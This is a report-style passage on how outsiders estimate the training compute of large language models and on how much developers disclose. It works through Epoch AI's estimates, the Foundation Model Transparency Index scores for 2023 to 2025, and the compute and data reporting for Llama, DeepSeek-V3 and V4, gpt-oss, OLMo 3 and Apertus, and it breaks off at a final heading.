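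According to the same notes, OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input as for GPT-4o's and 10 times as much for its output, while Epoch's compute estimates for the two models differ by a factor of only 1.7. Prices depend on the cost of running a model and on the seller's margin, so they might offer a clue to the number of active parameters, but not to the number of training tokens.

### Why a newer model may have taken less compute

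Until 2025, an outsider could reasonably assume that each new GPT had taken much more compute than the last. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 70-fold on the leaked figures. Another such increase would have put GPT-5 at around 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded instead that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. It argues that until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then made post-training far more productive. By Epoch's rough estimate, a developer using them could cut pretraining compute to a tenth and get the same performance.

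In Epoch's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training would produce an equally good model.

OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 and produced a stronger model. Epoch suggests the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires specially made tasks and a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Epoch thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August 2025.

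Epoch's conclusion that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 is an inference from OpenAI's incentives. Epoch gave no compute figure for GPT-5, and its estimate of a tenfold compute saving comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. Still, the conclusion gives reason to doubt that a higher version number or benchmark score means a larger training run. An estimate based on GPT-5's scores would very likely have put its training compute above GPT-4.5's.

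Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total. OpenAI later told reporters that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run so far. This fits the prediction, but the only evidence for it is OpenAI's statement.

### What the methods miss

Reinforcement learning is now the biggest problem for outside estimates. The model writes many attempts at each task, and generating them takes compute even when the developer discards most of them. The count of pretraining tokens includes none of this text. To estimate this compute, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many the developer used to adjust the parameters.

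Leaving post-training out of compute estimates hardly mattered when it was 1% of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to match it in eight months, and an estimate that covered only pretraining would then be half the true total. Epoch doesn't use its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on reasoning models such as o1 and o3, because their scores may relate to training compute differently.

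There is almost no public data on post-training compute. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student's profile of Epoch's data as of March 2026, found a separate figure for it in only one of 3,237 entries.

When a developer uses a large model to generate synthetic training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's compute total depends on whether it is defined to include the compute that went into the larger one. Epoch raises this question but doesn't settle it. OpenAI has named three earlier models that generated data for Astra, so the choice of definition could change Astra's total considerably.

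A figure for the final run also leaves out everything the developer tried and abandoned. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. It estimated that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may therefore have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

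Counting operations can fail for a mixture-of-experts model even after its total size leaks, because the count depends on how many experts work on each token. Hotz's rumour and the SemiAnalysis article give nearly the same total size for GPT-4, but Hotz didn't say how many of the eight experts he described were active per token. With 13 trillion tokens, training would take 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP if one expert of 220 billion parameters were active, 3.4 × 10^25 if two were, and 1.4 × 10^26 if all eight were.

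A company's total stock of chips also does little to narrow estimates of the compute used in a single training run, because it sets an upper limit far above any likely run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s in 2025, with roughly half going to research and training. Even a million H100s would be enough for dozens of training runs of GPT-4's size at the same time.

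### How much of the record is filled in

The smooth lines on Epoch AI's charts can hide how incomplete its database is. Epoch reports the following coverage for all 3,731 models in one version of the database.

| Item | Models with a value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Utilisation (MFU) | 63 | 2% |

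Epoch's compute figures include both stated and estimated totals, and Epoch records the method behind each one. Its coverage table shows that 62% of all the models have no compute figure, but it doesn't count the figures by method or give separate results for the 1,128 models Epoch considers notable. A breakdown is available for a smaller group, the 33 largest models of June 2025, of which one had a stated total, 24 had estimates and 8 had no figure.

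Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics about AI, relies on Epoch's data for its charts of model size and compute. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which the report attributes partly to leading developers no longer publishing them. Estimated compute has kept rising. The report says compute can be estimated "independently", but many of the estimates depend on leaks and executives' remarks. It does caution that the comparison between American and Chinese models "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years because American developers haven't reported their compute.

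Some estimates are also more precise than their inputs justify. The same report puts the emissions from training Grok 4 at 72,816 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but that figure depends on uncertain assumptions about chips, time and electricity.

Training compute is even harder to estimate for the closed models of 2026. Epoch's list from June 2025 predates them, and the ten items dated 4 November to 3 December 2026 on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* include no estimate of any single model's training compute. Epoch tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its own office tasks and estimated that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, but that sum covers everything the company does. Epoch may have compute figures for the new models in its database, where it aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but an entry doesn't have to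 include a compute figure.

OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, which supports only an illustrative calculation of training compute. If 100,000 GPUs each sustained 10^15 useful FLOP per second, a 30-day run would take 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and a 120-day run would take 1.0 × 10^27, so the unknown duration alone changes the result fourfold.

### Energy can be estimated, but the data mixture can't

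Outsiders can also use hardware estimates to estimate power and energy use. Epoch AI calculates power draw by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power, then by 1.82 for the rest of the server, and then by a factor for cooling and other losses in the building. For 25,000 A100s at 400 watts each, this gives about 20 megawatts. If the leak is right, GPT-4's final run would have used at most 43 to 48 gigawatt-hours over 90 to 100 days, more than 30 times the published estimate for GPT-3.

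None of these methods can recover the data mixture, because training a given model on a trillion tokens of novels takes the same compute as training it on a trillion tokens of computer code. Even the GPT-4 leak, which covered almost everything else, included little about data. In ykk648's copy, Patel and Wong wrote that OpenAI had gone through the text twice and the code four times, but they didn't say how much of the data was code. The 13 trillion tokens could therefore contain between 3.3 trillion and 6.5 trillion unique tokens. Patel and Wong also said they had found out little about the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

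The claims about specific data sources that circulated afterwards were even weaker. The Decoder mentioned speculation about Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and a large collection of textbooks. It also listed RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of web text, as part of GPT-4's training data. In their passage on the dataset's size, Patel and Wong had cited RefinedWeb only to show that the web had trillions of good tokens.

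## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored disclosure, 2023 to 2025

Outside estimates can fill only some of the gaps, so readers depend mostly on what developers choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure how much they disclose. Its average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025.

The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. On 13 October 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame described the Index as being in its third edition (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026). Wan and colleagues' paper, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026, covers the 2025 edition.

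### How the researchers score a company

Each of the 100 indicators is worth one point. The 2025 edition has 34 "upstream" indicators on data, computing and other resources, 30 on the model itself, and 36 "downstream" indicators on what happens after release, such as usage policies. The researchers gathered information differently for each edition.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average | Highest score |
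|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' searches of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' searches for 6 | 40.69 | 95 |

For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven agreed. The team wrote the reports itself for six others that it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The remaining ten took no part. One company that declined said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, but the three highest-scoring companies all sell to businesses.

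The researchers also had an AI agent search for information on the six companies. On average, for each company, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators and missed information that people had found on 8. But people did better on the upstream indicators, probably because that information tends to be deep inside a few long documents, such as model cards.

Two researchers then scored every indicator independently. Wan and colleagues report that the two agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then had a week to reply to its provisional scores. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 indicators, which raised their scores by 9.71 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work its staff put into the exercise.

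### The 2025 results on data and compute

Companies earned an average of 9.2 of the 34 upstream points (27%), but nearly half of the points in each of the other two groups. IBM earned all 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most 3 each, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

The table shows the three upstream categories most relevant to this report. Data acquisition (12 indicators) covers where the data came from. Data properties (5) covers the data's size and make-up and whether outsiders can inspect or rebuild it, and compute (9) includes hardware, energy and emissions. The model names come from Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

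| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% | 100% | 72 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% | 22% | 66 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 46 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 41 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 17% | 0% | 11% | 39 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 35 |
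| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% | 11% | 26 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18 |
| Midjourney, V7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 14 |
| Average | 31% | 15% | 26% | 40.69 |

In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the totals in the table produce the published average.

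The total score is a poor guide to what a company discloses about training, because every indicator counts equally. A company gets the same points for publishing its terms of use as for stating its training compute. Anthropic scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek even though it got no points for compute and DeepSeek disclosed its training time, its chips, its compute provider and how it divided computing among its teams.

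Even the low compute scores overstate how much some companies disclosed. Nine of the 13 named their compute provider, the only compute indicator that more than half of them satisfied. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI earned their only compute point this way, by saying that they had used their own machines. Only IBM and Writer stated how much compute the final training run used. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers whose models used the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, disclose the least about it.

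Eight companies earned none of the five points for data properties. One of them, AI21 Labs, earned 11 of the 12 points for data acquisition, so a company can explain where its data came from without saying how much it used. Only IBM named its suppliers of licensed data, although many news reports have described licensing deals between AI developers and publishers.

### What the compute indicators demand

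The Index's published company reports include the scoring guidance beside each answer. The table gives the wording of three compute indicators from Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*.

| Indicator | Question | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | "Is the amount of compute used in the model's final training run disclosed?" | An amount to one significant figure, with the method of measurement, covering the final model "across all model stages" |
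| Duration | "Is the amount of time required to build the model disclosed?" | "both the continuous duration of time required and the number of hardware hours used" |
| Hardware | "is the amount and type of hardware disclosed?" | The type and number of chips used for this model, with the number to one significant figure |

These requirements are reasonable because a careful developer should be able to meet all three. But the index gives no half points, so a useful report can still earn no points.

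In its report on Llama 4, for example, Meta said it had used a cumulative 7.38 million GPU-hours on H100 chips and gave each chip's power rating. It didn't say how many chips it had used, so it earned no point for hardware. It also earned no point for the amount of compute, because it gave no total in FLOP. Its two points in the compute category appear to have been for its provider and its carbon emissions. If so, the GPU-hours earned no point for duration.

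Readers can still estimate compute from Meta's figure of 7.38 million GPU-hours. At the H100's usual peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 30% to 50%, the total is between 7.9 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It could be higher if Meta used a faster number format. OpenAI published nothing that would allow such an estimate for o3, and both companies scored zero on these three indicators.

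Wan and colleagues list Meta's 2025 answer as a partial step backwards because the company had reported in 2024 that it used 16,000 A100s. Only the 2024 answer met the hardware requirement, but the 2025 answer is more useful for estimating compute.

The same limitation affects studies that borrow the indicators, including Islam and Zaman's audit of open-weight releases.

### What IBM and Writer disclosed

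IBM reported 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP for the final run of Granite 3.0 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It multiplied 832,102 H100 GPU-hours by a measured speed of 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour. IBM also disclosed that it had trained the model on 12 trillion tokens, so a reader can check the total by counting operations:

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The two totals differ by about 2%. This match is informative, unlike the one for GPT-3, because IBM calculated its total from chip-hours and measured speed rather than from the formula. The measured speed implies a utilisation of 19%, well below the 30% to 50% that outsiders usually assume. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 40% would have estimated about twice the true compute.

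IBM put the total cost at $10 million:

- $4 million for data processing
- $2 million for searches for the best training settings
- $2 million for the final pretraining run
- $2 million for post-training, including experiments

These are estimates based on a price of $2.25 per GPU-hour, with the cost of shared work divided among the models that benefited from it. The final pretraining run accounts for a fifth of the total, so an estimate of that run's cost alone would miss four-fifths of what IBM spent on the model. IBM also put the compute for the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, at 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than nine times the figure for the 8B model's final run.

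Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, reported a cost of $7 million to $8 million for Palmyra X5. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, it also shows its calculation of compute for the final run:

6 × 5 × 10^10 active parameters × 4 × 10^12 tokens = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The calculation covers only pretraining tokens, although the guidance asks for all stages. Including the 80 billion tokens that Writer reported for fine-tuning would add about 2%.

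The researchers check whether an answer is clear and complete, but they generally can't check whether it is true. Some of the figures that earned full marks don't fit together. IBM said it trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 chips over 120 days and used 832,102 GPU-hours, but that many chips would use those hours in 45 days. The chips may have been idle or doing other work for much of the time, but IBM didn't say so. Writer put its total compute, including experiments, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at peak speed, H100s at $2 an hour would cost about $17 million for that much compute, more than twice what Writer said it had spent on the whole model.

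The scoring is also lenient in places. The Index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's model, but accepted compute, energy and duration figures for Granite 3.0. IBM earned five of its 12 data acquisition points by saying it had used no customer data and commissioned no new data from people. A company that did commission such data would have to disclose its instructions to workers and their pay to earn the same points. Writer earned a point for saying it didn't know the working conditions of the people who produced some of its data.

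IBM received a perfect score for data without disclosing its data mixture. It said that finance and business made up 40% of the documents and news and politics 10%, but these percentages describe the collection before IBM selected from it for training. The guidance calls for the composition of the data used in training. IBM, the most open company in the Index, therefore left out the kind of proportions that OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020.

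### How much of the decline is real

News reports about the 2025 edition have focused on the fall from 58 to 40. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) cites the fall as evidence that overall disclosure has declined. Stanford University (2025) announced the results with an important caveat, asking readers to keep the changed criteria in mind.

Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, and only 9 were the same as before. The researchers made the other 36 by modifying, merging or splitting earlier ones. Some became harder to satisfy. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing in general terms what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier. For instance, a company now has to name only its five largest data sources of each kind. Wan and colleagues don't report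 how the 2024 disclosures would have scored under the new criteria, so readers can't tell how much of the fall comes from stricter marking.

The group of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the Index, and they averaged 21.5. The five companies that dropped out after 2024 had averaged more than 60. For the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, the average fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of 5 or 6 points, compared with 17 points for the overall average.

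Some companies' scores changed much more than this smaller figure suggests. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other seven companies lost an average of about 14. Meta and Mistral account for roughly two-thirds of those losses.

Fewer companies also agreed to write their own reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed in 2024 (14 reports) and 30% in 2025 (7 reports). In 2025, company-written reports averaged 54 points and researcher-written reports averaged 25. Part of that gap reflects which companies chose to take part, but some indicators are hard to satisfy without a company-written report. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

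The same effect had raised scores in 2024. In their reports that year, companies published information they had never made public, on 16.6 indicators on average, and several gave their training compute for the first time. So the Index itself caused part of the rise from 37 to 58. When companies later stopped filling in the reports, readers lost a source of information, even if those companies' other documents hadn't changed.

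Several of these changes contributed to Mistral's loss of 37 points. The company submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from a model that anyone could download to a closed one. Its score doesn't separate their effects.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that withheld something they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its compute, energy and emissions figures, as well as the size of its dataset, which it had given as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024. It referred readers to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes for information on environmental effects. OpenAI lost its one compute point because it no longer named Microsoft Azure as its provider. Meta stopped describing all the stages of training and their purposes.

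Some declines in disclosure don't affect the scores. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained on 768 A100s and 2,048 TPU v4 chips. In 2025, it described about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60 to 40 between NVIDIA and Google. Wan and colleagues note that the 2025 answer was less precise, but the company did not lose a point.

These cases show that some companies, including OpenAI and Meta, became more secretive about particular facts, but they don't justify reading the fall from 58 to 40 as a one-third drop in the industry's disclosure between 2024 and 2025.

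### Company choice and outside pressure

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. Yet all the companies face some version of these pressures, and their upstream scores range from 0 to 34. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mainly on how much priority each company gives it.

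IBM and Writer show that a company can publish its compute and costs and stay in business, but they have less reason to keep these figures secret than the largest developers do. IBM's training compute, 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP, is about a fortieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was released two years earlier. Rivals can't learn much about building a frontier model from the budget of a much smaller one. IBM also advertises Granite to businesses as a model they can trust, so disclosure helps it sell the product.

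The scores also suggest that disclosure depends partly on a company's commercial position, not only on its preferences. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) earned around five times as many upstream points on average as the others. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are in similar positions, received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators.

A company's type of business only partly explains how much it discloses. Amazon is in the business-focused group but earned just one compute point. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year and a half, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its compute while still selling mainly to businesses. These companies evidently could choose whether to disclose.

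The Index covers only 13 companies, four of them in the business-focused group, which is too few to measure how much each influence matters. Most likely, a company's market determines how much disclosure would help or harm its business, and its managers then decide whether to accept the harm. For the largest developers, the harm is probably greater than IBM's example suggests. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make companies more open about many of these subjects, but they expect the EU's requirement for public summaries of training data to raise scores from 2026.

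## Open-weight reports from Llama to DeepSeek-V4, 2023 to 2026

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and inspect its architecture. But the download contains no record of what text the model was trained on, how much text was used, or which chips were used to train it. People depend on the developer's report for those facts as much as they do with a closed model.

An open-weight developer can't hide its model's size, so if it publishes the number of training tokens, readers can estimate the pretraining compute with the formula C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. In their audit of October 2026, Islam and Zaman credited 23 of 27 open-weight releases with stating the size of their data, but only one, the first Llama release, with naming its main public datasets.

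### Llama's sources, named and then dropped

In *LLaMA*, Meta claimed to have matched the best models of the time using only publicly available data. It listed all seven data sources and their shares, which readers needed to judge that claim. Besides web text and Wikipedia, the mix contained 4.5% code from GitHub, 4.5% books, 2.5% scientific preprints and 2% questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

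The Llama paper listed Books3, a collection that contained pirated copies of published books, among its training data sources. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta and cited the paper as evidence. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 with a report that left out the sources. The lawsuit may have had nothing to do with the change, since Meta had presumably written most of the report before the suit and gave no reason for the omission.

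*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. Islam and Zaman scored the first Llama release at 10 out of 24 and Llama 2 at 6. Meta lost seven points, including those for disclosing how it acquired and processed the data, how long training took and how many chips it used. It gained three for disclosing which languages were in the data, whether it used data from its own products, and who owned the computers.

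Meta restored some of this a year later in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers Llama 3.1. It again gave the type and number of chips and explained how it had cleaned the data, with a detailed account of how it filtered web pages. These disclosures raised the score to 8. Meta still didn't disclose where most of the text came from. Over the three releases, the score for data acquisition fell from 2 to 1 to 0, while the score for processing went from 3 to 0 and back to 3.

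Even the fuller parts of the Llama 3.1 report have gaps. Meta described software that identifies 176 languages but didn't say what share of the data each language made up, so Llama 3.1 missed a point that Llama 2 had earned. Meta also checked for train-test overlap by searching for shared sequences of eight tokens, but didn't publish a result for every test.

Meta released Llama 4 with a model card but no technical report. It reported about 40 trillion training tokens for the smaller model, Scout, and 22 trillion for the larger one, Maverick. It said the data included public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its AI assistant. This was more than Meta had previously said about its own products, but it didn't name any outside datasets in the card.

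### What DeepSeek-V3 cost to train

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave an unusually complete account of the compute used to train its V3 model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips, and listed the GPU-hours for each training stage.

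| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's GPU-hour figures are consistent with the rest of its report. The company says training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its cluster. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 55 days.

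The $5.576 million cost of training V3 is hypothetical. DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster and multiplied the GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. At $4 an hour, the figure would be $11.2 million.

Because DeepSeek published both the token count and the GPU-hours, readers can work out the utilisation instead of guessing it. Counting operations gives

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

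The pretraining hours come to 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so each chip performed about 3.4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. Utilisation was therefore 35% of peak.

However, DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which has twice the peak, and utilisation against that peak was only 17%. Neither figure is exact, because DeepSeek kept attention and some other parts of the model in more precise formats. The operation count is also slightly low, because it leaves out attention and a small extra module that learns to predict one token further ahead.

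An outsider who had only the GPU-hours could easily have misestimated the training compute. Assuming 40% utilisation and the 16-bit peak gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the operation count. Using the 8-bit peak instead gives 7.6 × 10^24, more than twice the operation count.

DeepSeek warned that its total covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Those experiments included training two smaller models on roughly a trillion tokens each to test its 8-bit method. The larger model was about the size of DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, so training it took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of V3's pretraining. DeepSeek also trained a model of that size in 16-bit format for comparison.

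The total also leaves out the training of a separate R1-series model, which DeepSeek used to help teach V3 to reason. Because the total is hours multiplied by a price, it excludes salaries and data.

### How people misread the figure in January 2025

DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure in December 2024, but it became widely known only after the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On 27 January, NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Journalists and investors took the figure, often rounded up to $6 million, as the cost of R1 or even of DeepSeek's whole effort, and compared it with the billions American companies were spending on data centres.

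The figure was for V3, not R1, but that was the smaller mistake, because R1 added little to the cost. DeepSeek later put R1's extra training at $294,000 in a Nature paper published in September 2025, so the two models together cost less than $6 million at the same rental price.

Comparing the cost of one training run with a company's whole budget was a much bigger error. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made this point in the same January essay where he discussed the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which he thought had cost about $1 billion. If so, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from its American competitors'. As a competitor, Amodei was not neutral, but the distinction holds however many chips DeepSeek owned.

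Many people repeated DeepSeek's cost total without the next sentence, which listed what the total excluded. It would be unfair to blame DeepSeek for that omission, since it also showed its calculation and called the rental price an assumption.

The confusion continued in *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), which compared a cost of $5–6 million for DeepSeek with about $100 million for GPT-4o. OpenAI has never published a cost for GPT-4o, and the $100 million figure resembles one Sam Altman gave for GPT-4, an older model. The paper also attributed the GPU-hours to a version of V3 released in March 2025, but DeepSeek had published those GPU-hours three months earlier.

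A fairer comparison is with the largest Llama 3.1 model, for which Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining compute, between 11 and 12 times the pretraining figure for V3. The two developers used similar amounts of text, so nearly all the difference comes from design. The Llama model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion. V3 took little compute to train by the standards of 2024, but the comparison leaves out what either company spent on developing its model before the final training run.

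### What DeepSeek kept and dropped in the V4 report

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next generation of models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion.

Readers can therefore still estimate the pretraining compute:

- V4-Pro: 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13 = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times the figure for V3.
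- V4-Flash: 6 × 1.3 × 10^10 × 3.2 × 10^13 = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter less than V3.

These estimates are probably too low because DeepSeek trained both models on texts of up to a million tokens, which adds to the attention computation that the formula omits.

The V4 report omits the cost table that spared readers of the V3 report from having to estimate GPU-hours and cost. Türkoğlu's November 2026 audit of both reports records a compute figure for V3 and none for V4. Islam and Zaman gave V4-Flash no credit on any of their four compute indicators. As an illustration only, if V4-Pro had run on the same chips at the same speed as V3, its pretraining would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour.

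Post-training is now a larger gap in compute estimates. For V3 it took 5,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.2% of the total, so an outsider could safely leave it out. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, agent tasks and other areas, and then trained a single model to imitate them. The estimates above include none of this work.

DeepSeek continued to disclose many engineering details, including the number and width of the layers, the learning rates, the batch sizes and the order in which it lengthened the training texts. Of these, only the layer details can be read from the weights. V3 had trained without serious interruption, but V4's error rate jumped suddenly during training, and the jumps recurred even after DeepSeek returned to an earlier saved version. DeepSeek described two remedies, one of which slows training by about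 20% while active, and admitted that it doesn't fully understand why they work. This information could save a competitor a lot of money, and a closed developer would be unlikely to publish it.

The data section of *DeepSeek-V4* is much vaguer. DeepSeek says it built on V3's data, removed web pages that software had mass-produced from templates, assembled a larger multilingual collection, and favoured long documents such as scientific papers. It lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents as categories, but doesn't give their shares or name any sources. A reader who wants to train a similar model can still learn a lot, but an author can't find out whether DeepSeek used a particular book.

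Other open-weight reports from 2026 show a similar pattern. In the report on Solar Open, from the South Korean company Upstage, Türkoğlu's coders found a token count and a partial description of the data but no compute figure. Islam and Zaman gave Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral, 3 points out of 24, none of them for data or compute. Reflection AI disclosed more about Beam, including the number of chips it used for reinforcement learning and how long that stage lasted, both of which the V4 report omits.

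### gpt-oss, OLMo 3 and Apertus

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The model card gives the architecture in detail, which the weights would have revealed anyway. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. OpenAI described the data as "trillions of tokens" of text, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge, but did not name its sources. It said it had filtered out dangerous biological information.

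OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours. It had not given GPU-hours for GPT-4 or any of its later closed models. If utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the training used 2.2 × 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about the scale of DeepSeek-V3. Using all of that compute for pretraining would have required 70 trillion to 120 trillion tokens, at least twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4. The hours therefore probably include a large amount of reinforcement learning, or utilisation was low. Readers can't tell which, because OpenAI didn't divide the hours by stage.

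The table compares what the developers of these open-weight models published. It shows the largest model in each release, except for Llama 4.

| Model | Training tokens | Description of the data | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (2023) | 1.4 trillion | Seven sources with shares | 1.02 million (A100) |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion | "Publicly available sources" | 1.72 million (A100) |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 15.6 trillion | Shares by purpose, no sources | 30.8 million (H100) |
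| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | Partial | 2.79 million (H800), by stage |
| Llama 4 (2025) | 40 trillion and 22 trillion | Types, including Meta's own products | 7.38 million (H100), two models |
| gpt-oss (2025) | "Trillions" | Subjects only | 2.1 million (H100), stages unclear |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | Categories without shares | None found |

Developers of fully open models also publish the training data or the means to rebuild it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released OLMo 3 in late 2025 with its training data, its code and versions of the model saved during training. Researchers can search the text for a particular document, which they couldn't do with only a written description of the data.

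OLMo 3 was also the only one of Islam and Zaman's 41 entries to earn credit for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out. It lost credit that OLMo 2 had earned for disclosing its total compute, its compute provider and the earlier models it derived from, but it gained three other points, so its score stayed at 17. The missing compute figure matters little here, since anyone can calculate it from the model's size and the amount of training text.

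The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They removed pages from old web crawls if the site had since disallowed AI crawlers. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the figure for DeepSeek-V3. Fully open models are therefore not limited to small experiments, though all of them so far have used far less compute than the largest closed models.

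### The October audit

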